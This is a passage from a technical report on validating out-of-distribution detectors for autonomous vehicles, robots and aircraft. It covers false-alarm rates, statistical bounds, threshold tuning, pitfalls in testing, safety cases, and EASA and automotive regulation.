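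To do this calculation for a real car, engineers need to know how often such events occur, which they cannot learn from a simulator. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) argues that they need enough real driving data to estimate the frequency of each scenario in which the system fails. Failing to detect the vehicle ahead is a priority because it would happen often, while failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing may be an acceptable risk. Many test sets do not reflect these frequencies. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a study of driving monitors, uses test cases selected for diversity, so the share of alarms that were correct in its tests does not apply to ordinary traffic.

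Rarity also affects whether an alarm is worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping a robot and starting again costs less than ignoring the monitor:

f* = p / (1 − p) × d·c·(T − t) / K,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures caught, c the cost of one time step, T the length of a failed run, t the time of the alarm, and K the cost of a false alarm. They counted a reset as one unit and the median successful run as 0.1. For the monitor that checks whether the arm is making progress, p was 0.137, d was 0.879, T − t was 87 steps and K was about 1.24, so f* was about 1%. The monitor actually flagged 7.25% of successful runs, which made it more expensive than no monitor. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the policy and the timing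 of its false alarms.

These limits apply to robots whose failures only waste time, since every failed run in the study was a timeout. A crash does far more harm than a needless stop, so a car can tolerate many more false alarms per failure prevented. The calculation is still worth repeating for the car, using the harm done by its crashes and needless stops.

The same study shows why a correct alarm may not prevent a failure. The researchers saved the simulator's state at regular intervals during each run, then restarted from those points with different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had a saved point from which the policy was likely to succeed by continuing. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response was likely to work from any saved point, so an earlier alarm would not have helped.

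### How much a clean result proves

If a detector makes no mistake in n independent trials, its true error rate p may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Some settings of Cai and Koutsoukos' braking detectors raised no false alarms in 108 normal episodes, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the false-alarm rate per episode. At about 514 seven-second episodes an hour, that allows up to 14 false alarms an hour. For the settings with two false alarms, the bound is about 5.7% per episode. No detector missed any of the 92 OOD episodes, which gives an upper bound of 3.2% on the miss rate.

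Even these bounds are too favorable, because the researchers apparently chose the settings using the same episodes. The bounds also apply only to the tested situation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle in simulated rain, and not to fog or pedestrians.

| To show, with 95% confidence | A team needs, without a single error |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 false alarm per hour | 3 hours of normal driving |
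| Fewer than 1 false alarm per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of normal driving |
| A miss rate below 1 in 100 | About 300 independent OOD events |
| A miss rate below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 independent OOD events |

One miss raises the last requirement to about 47,000 events. All the frames from one storm count as a single event. If a real event occurred every 14 hours, collecting 30,000 of them would take about 420,000 hours of driving, or seven months for 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing of whole vehicles could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to cover the full range of situations.

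Engineers can therefore measure false alarms with real driving alone, but this is impractical for very low miss rates. To measure misses, they have to stage or simulate most of the events, so the result depends on how realistic those events are.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but not that engineers can find it. In 2024, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* tested how much worse the chosen threshold is when engineers do not know which threats the system will face. It used Guérin and colleagues' design, with three image datasets, two network architectures and nine threats per dataset, such as new classes or blur. Applying four detection methods to each combination of dataset and architecture gave 24 monitors, which had to reject wrong predictions.

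For each of the 216 combinations, the researchers set the threshold on four different collections of data: normal images alone, normal images plus the threat under test, normal images plus the eight other threats, and all of these together. They then measured the monitor on separate images. They used two criteria for choosing the threshold. One was F1, with the rarer kind of image repeated to balance the set. The other was the g-mean,

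g = √(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of correct predictions accepted).

The balancing was necessary because plain F1 had set the threshold so low in 116 of 864 trials that the monitor rejected everything.

Thresholds worked best when they were set with examples of the actual threat, and examples of other threats did not make up for the lack of these. When the researchers compared the best version of each approach, thresholds set with normal images alone gave a better g-mean than those set with normal images plus other threats, and F1 did not differ significantly. Adding the actual threat to eight others did not significantly improve the results, because the other threats outnumbered it.

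One example from the study shows how much can depend on this choice. It concerns a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.848, and the researchers picked it partly because the approaches differed so much:

| Data used to set the threshold (g-mean) | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 91% | 68% |
| Normal images and the actual threat | 88% | 71% |
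| Normal images and other threats | 61% | 84% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in all three rows, but tuning on the wrong threats made the detector miss 39% of the errors instead of 12%.

The common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions missed more errors than a threshold chosen for the g-mean, so its g-mean and F1 scores were worse. But the g-mean is unsuitable for a car because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the example, the resulting monitor rejected about 30% of correct predictions, which would make it unusable on a road where errors are rare. For the braking system, it is more useful to set the threshold from normal drives and the number of false alarms the car can tolerate. The team can then test the threshold on threats it did not use for tuning, and expect lower performance than in studies that tuned on the threat itself.

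### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues measured how much monitors help a network that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 images and tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that did not closely match the true one.

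Three monitors checked each image in turn. The first compared the aircraft's position and angles with the operational design domain. The second compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal features lay inside boxes drawn around the features of correct training detections. In the table, every percentage is a share of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

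| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many usable images for safety-critical use. On these mostly familiar images, only the monitor of network features was clearly better than a random baseline at choosing which images to reject.

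The researchers then corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. The table shows some results for the image-property monitor.

| Corruption | Strength | Network wrong | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | Small | 27.2% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| | Medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| | Large | 40.7% | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| Fog | Small | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
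| | Medium | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% |
| | Large | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% |
| Random noise | Small | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% |
| | Large | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

At medium strength, frosted-glass blur almost doubled the network's error rate, but this monitor still rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. A test at only the largest strength would have missed this and made the monitor look sensitive to the blur. In dense fog, the monitor made the opposite mistake, rejecting 95% of the images although the network was right about 71% of them.

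The monitor of network features did badly on corrupted images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, but the monitor caught errors in only 4.7%. Noise that disrupts the network can also disrupt a monitor that depends on the network's features.

None of these monitors uses an encoder trained for detection, so the figures cannot be used to predict how a VAE would perform. The test design would still suit a VAE, because it measures both errors caught and correct answers lost at each strength.

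### How a test can mislead

If the team tunes the threshold on the test episodes, the detector usually produces false alarms or misses on new episodes that it did not produce in the original test. A result that changes when the threshold moves slightly is a warning sign within the original test. Having neighbouring frames in both the training and test sets also makes the detector look better than it is. If it does worse after the team regroups the data by drive or place, the first result depended on test frames that were near-copies of training frames.

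Software that draws rain onto images can also change the sharpness or compression of the whole picture, and the detector may respond to those changes instead of the rain. Engineers can check this by passing normal images through the same software with the rain set to zero. If the scores rise, the detector is responding at least partly to the software's other changes. Drawn rain also leaves out drops on the lens, spray from other cars and reflections on the road.

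Some shifts are so easy to detect that they don't show whether a detector is good. If a detector that measures only average brightness does nearly as well as the one under test, the test needs harder cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues built such a test from 655 mislabeled ImageNet photographs that belong to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. Every combination of network and detector they tried accepted at least 51% of these images when set to accept 95% of normal ones. For leading methods, this miss rate was 3.8 times the rate on NINCO, an earlier test set that researchers had cleaned by hand.

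Mislabelled test images can distort the result in either direction. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), more than half of the images in some widely used OOD sets show objects from the normal classes, so a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. Conversely, a class may be labelled OOD while its images remain in the detector's training data. The detector then learns that class as normal and can score OOD images as more normal than normal ones. Inspecting the most confident "mistakes" often reveals both problems. *ICONIC-444* (2026) also notes that pretrained encoders may have been trained on images similar to the test set, which inflates their results.

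In robot tests, the length of a run can reveal whether it failed. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' study, every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted time steps reached an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers considered only an early part of each run.

A detector that rejects images that are new but harmless can pass every test that measures only how many OOD images it catches. Engineers can find this problem only by also checking the network's answers on the rejected images, as in the landing comparison.

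### From simulation to the road

Simulation lets engineers repeat the same crash with and without the detector, which no road test can do. But the detector's scores in simulation may not match its scores on the real machine. *EvoEye* (2026), which trains safety monitors in simulation, acknowledges that simulators do not fully reproduce sensors, vehicle movements or traffic. Its monitor reads the driving system's internal signals instead of images, but these signals may also be distributed differently on a real road. Before relying on misses measured in simulation, a team should compare the detector's scores on matching normal drives in simulation and on the road. If the scores differ, the team should recalibrate the detector on real data and repeat the test.

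A test on real hardware can still use a simulated shift. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) tested its detector on a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table, using images from the robot's own camera. The researchers imitated a failing sensor by adding random noise to the images in software. Their method raised the alarm sooner than an earlier conformal martingale for every shift they tried. The experiment is good evidence that the method works with a real camera, but weaker evidence that it would detect a real camera fault.

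A few staged events can connect the two kinds of evidence. On a closed track, engineers could spray the lens with water or drive towards a soft dummy car in fog, then reproduce these events in the simulator. If the detection delays and scores agree, the results from the thousands of simulated events become more credible. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector silently on public roads. If a human is driving, the camera views will differ slightly from those under the learned controller, which would have steered and braked differently.

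### Inputs that an adversary chooses

These error rates hold only if the test cases resemble what the machine will meet. An adversary looks for inputs the detector misses, so a miss rate of one in 10,000 gives little protection if someone can find one such input and use it repeatedly.

Cai and Koutsoukos' detectors flagged every set of painted lines, but those lines targeted only the steering network. The result therefore does not apply to an attacker who also tries to keep the detector's score low. Cai and Koutsoukos list simultaneous attacks on the steering and detector networks as future work.

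A separate team should carry out this part of the test, with a fixed amount of time and a statement of what the team was allowed to know about the detector. The worst case the team finds is more informative than its average success. If the team can defeat the camera network and the detector together, retraining on the inputs it found may not stop the next attempt, so the car needs a check that does not depend on the camera.

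## Making the safety case to a regulator

Engineers use a safety case to argue that a car is safe enough to use, because good test results alone do not show this. Hodge and colleagues define a safety case as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. In it, the engineers describe the system, its purpose and its surroundings, and derive each component's safety requirements from those of the whole system. The developers must get the safety case approved before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. Industries vary widely in how they decide whether a system is safe enough.

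### A safety case for the braking car

The main claim could be that, in the specified conditions, a perception error makes the car hit a stationary vehicle less than once in N hours of driving. These conditions might cover approaches at up to 100 km/h on dry and wet roads. The team and the regulator should agree on N before testing starts.

Five sub-claims support the main claim, and the published braking experiments provide only part of the evidence:

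| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Evidence from the braking experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the normal data represent the specified conditions | A comparison of the data with every specified range and combination of conditions | 8,160 simulated images with light rain and a stationary car |
| **Detection:** the alarm responds to dangerous shifts and rarely to anything else | Tests of the finished detector on new shifts, and many hours of normal driving | No misses in 92 rainy episodes, and about 13 minutes of normal driving |
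| **Timing:** the alarm leaves enough room to stop | The longest plausible delay, measured on the car's own computer | Average delays, and computing times from a desktop computer |
| **Fallback:** the car can stop safely without the camera | Closed-loop tests in the conditions that trigger alarms | None, since the simulations ended at the alarm |
| **Upkeep:** the other four sub-claims remain true in service | Records, regular reviews and rules for recalibration | None |

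No evidence supports the fallback, but a team could get some from ordinary engineering tests, such as braking with radar on a wet track. Detection is the weakest part of the case, because the detector has to recognise conditions that nobody has listed, and a team can test only the ones it has thought of. The team could limit the detection claim to listed conditions, but it would then need another protection for the rest, such as a radar system that brakes whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

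Each sub-claim also limits how much the others can contribute to safety. Suppose a dangerous shift occurs once every 1,000 hours, the detector catches 97% of these shifts, 95% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then stops the car safely in 99% of cases. The protection works in 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 91%, of dangerous shifts and fails about once every 11,400 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day would have such a failure about every six days. Perfect detection would lengthen the interval only to about 16,800 hours, because some alarms would still come too late.

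Each percentage has to come from cases that passed the previous step. A fallback that stops the car in 99% of tests on dry roads may do much worse in the rainstorms that trigger the alarm.

### Why a monitor does not replace evidence about the network

Aviation regulators have examined this kind of argument in detail. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020–2021 project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Its main example is a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

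The project treats OOD detection as essential because test results can support a performance guarantee for a neural network only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the images used in development. The OOD detector checks this during operation.

Cima and colleagues describe two ways to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Engineers can compare measured quantities, such as altitude or image brightness, with their expected ranges and distributions. These checks are easy to explain, but they cover only the quantities the designers thought of. Engineers can also compress each image with an autoencoder and examine the latent vector. This method is more powerful, but it is hard to determine which part of the latent space normal images occupy and how they are distributed within it.

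If images come from their usual distribution, their latent vectors follow the corresponding latent distribution. If the latent vectors do not follow it, that is evidence that the images have changed. The converse does not hold, because the encoder may have discarded whatever changed in the images. A safety case can therefore cite an alarm as evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

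For traffic detection, Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness, contrast and entropy separately in different parts of the image, since another aircraft may appear anywhere in it. Suppose glare raises the brightness of one sixteenth of the image from 100 to 255. The average brightness of the whole image rises by less than 10, which might be within the normal range, although the glare could hide an aircraft completely.

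The project objects most strongly to using a monitor to justify demanding less evidence about the network. An American standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, describes a simplex arrangement of this kind, in which the monitor and the simpler controller have gone through an assurance process but the complex function has not. EASA does not recognise this standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

Cima and colleagues discuss an aircraft that uses a neural network to find the centreline as it taxis along a runway. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite positioning and motion sensors place it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm's output conflicts with the network's, or if a VAE classifies the image as OOD. The system's designers described the VAE as "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it to enforce safety.

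They raise several problems with this kind of design. Standing still may be dangerous on a runway, and a needless stop disrupts other traffic. The monitor may have to be as complex as the network to recognise danger, and adding that complexity to the network instead would probably make the system more reliable. Switching between controllers can create new hazards. Even a perfect monitor would not make the network's failures less frequent.

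The objection about complexity applies most clearly to a monitor that repeats the network's task, such as finding the other aircraft. An OOD detector has a different task, which may need a smaller network. But the other objections apply to it fully, and even a small detector needs evidence that it works. Cima and colleagues conclude that the neural network, the software that tracks its results over time and the OOD detector should together have a high assurance level. For the braking car, this means the detector needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the distance network, which still needs its own evidence for normal conditions.

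### What EASA asks for

The most specific request for OOD detection is in a concept paper that EASA published in March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that work with them as a team. Several of its objectives concern monitoring:

- The system should be able to check that its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution (objective EXP-05).
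- It should be able to check that its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06) and have the specified level of confidence (EXP-07).
- The results of these checks should be among the recorded data (EXP-08).

The words "range and distribution" in the first objective refer to two different checks. In the braking experiment, the rain setting for the training images was spread evenly between 0 and 20. If a car drove for a month with the setting always between 18 and 20, every image would be within the range, but the distribution would have changed, so the network's average error in the original tests would no longer predict its average error on the road. A detector that examines one frame at a time might never raise an alarm, so engineers also need to compare large groups of recent inputs with the training data.

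None of these objectives requires a latent space. An applicant could propose ordinary sensors, measurements of image brightness, a VAE or some combination, but would have to show that the choice meets the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the framework for giving developers only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its neural networks. This step is particularly hard for a latent-space detector, because a latent distance has no fixed relationship to specified conditions such as visibility and altitude.

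*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes EASA's concept paper as requiring "mandatory supervision" of environmental conditions and a check that they match the training distribution. This is accurate on the technical content, but "mandatory" overstates the concept paper's legal status. Its objectives use "should", and EASA states that the document is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, so an applicant may have to address the objectives before they become law.

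### From guidance to binding rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal was the first of two stages. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the regulations for individual areas of aviation.

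The proposal had not become a rule by September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that, on 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. The second proposal had not yet appeared.

NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. An aircraft system that acted without a human supervisor would fall under Level 3 (advanced automation). EASA addressed that level in Proposed Issue 03, a new draft of the concept paper, which it released in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, the method used to train the braking controller.

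These documents do not lower the standard set by existing aviation law. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The agency also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A VAE that only selects images for later review would therefore need less evidence than one that can trigger emergency braking.

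The difference between a standard and a regulation also matters for road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component is broken, such as a network misjudging a distance in heavy rain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and neither prescribes a particular detector. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding for vehicle approvals in the countries that apply it. It requires the system to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and to respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer can choose how the system detects these conditions.

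### Keeping the safety case valid

Approval covers the system and the conditions described in the safety case, and both can change. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to log, during operation, any evidence that would invalidate the case. If developers found from the braking car's records that a dangerous shift occurred every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the calculated interval between failures would fall from about 11,400 hours to 1,140. The case might then no longer support its main claim, even if the detector still worked as it did in the tests.

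Under EASA's concept paper, recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts operating. The data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour. Engineers should be able to use them to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it, and to follow trends over longer periods.

For the braking car, a rolling store of the last 30 seconds would hold 600 frames. When an alarm goes off, the car could save these frames with their scores, the distance estimates, the threshold, the fallback's actions and the software versions. The operator can use the records to check whether daily use is safe, and the manufacturer can use them to look for gradual drift in the inputs. Accident investigators also need the data, so the recorder may have to survive a crash, though the first two uses don't require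 this.

Engineers can find some of the detector's misses after the car has braked to a stop. If a short-range sensor measures a final gap of 2 m, and wheel measurements show that the car travelled 60 m after a certain frame, the obstacle was 62 m away at that frame. A recorded estimate of 73 m would be 11 m too long. If the detector raised no alarm, engineers should add the approach to their list of misses. This method works only when the obstacle is stationary and the car's path is nearly straight, but it provides labelled errors from real driving with little extra effort.

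#### After a new network or camera

A threshold is valid only for the score distribution on which engineers calibrated it. Suppose that scores for normal frames follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 7.33 then flags 1% of normal frames, or about 720 an hour at 20 frames per second. If a new camera raises the mean to 6, the same threshold flags about 9%, or more than 6,600 an hour.

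If a retrained encoder lowered every score by 1, only about 30 normal frames an hour would exceed the old threshold, which would look like an improvement. But an unfamiliar image that used to score 8 would now score 7 and no longer count as suspicious. A sudden fall in false alarms after an update is therefore a reason to check whether the detector has become less sensitive.

After retraining the encoder, engineers can run their stored calibration drives through it and set a new threshold from the new scores, provided they kept those drives out of the retraining data. If they replace the camera, they need new calibration images, because the old ones no longer represent what the encoder will receive.

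Adjusting the new camera's pictures to match the old ones does not remove this need. Cima and colleagues point out that software can give a very dark image normal brightness, but the result may contain different information from a picture taken in good light. The brightness measurement would then look normal even though the pictures still differ in some other property that nobody is tracking.

If engineers retrain only the distance network and leave a separate VAE detector unchanged, the VAE still gives each image the same score. Its false-alarm calibration can therefore remain valid if the car still encounters the same mix of images. But the new network may fail on different images, so the earlier evidence that alarms coincide with dangerous errors no longer applies. The team has to repeat those tests and the closed-loop tests.
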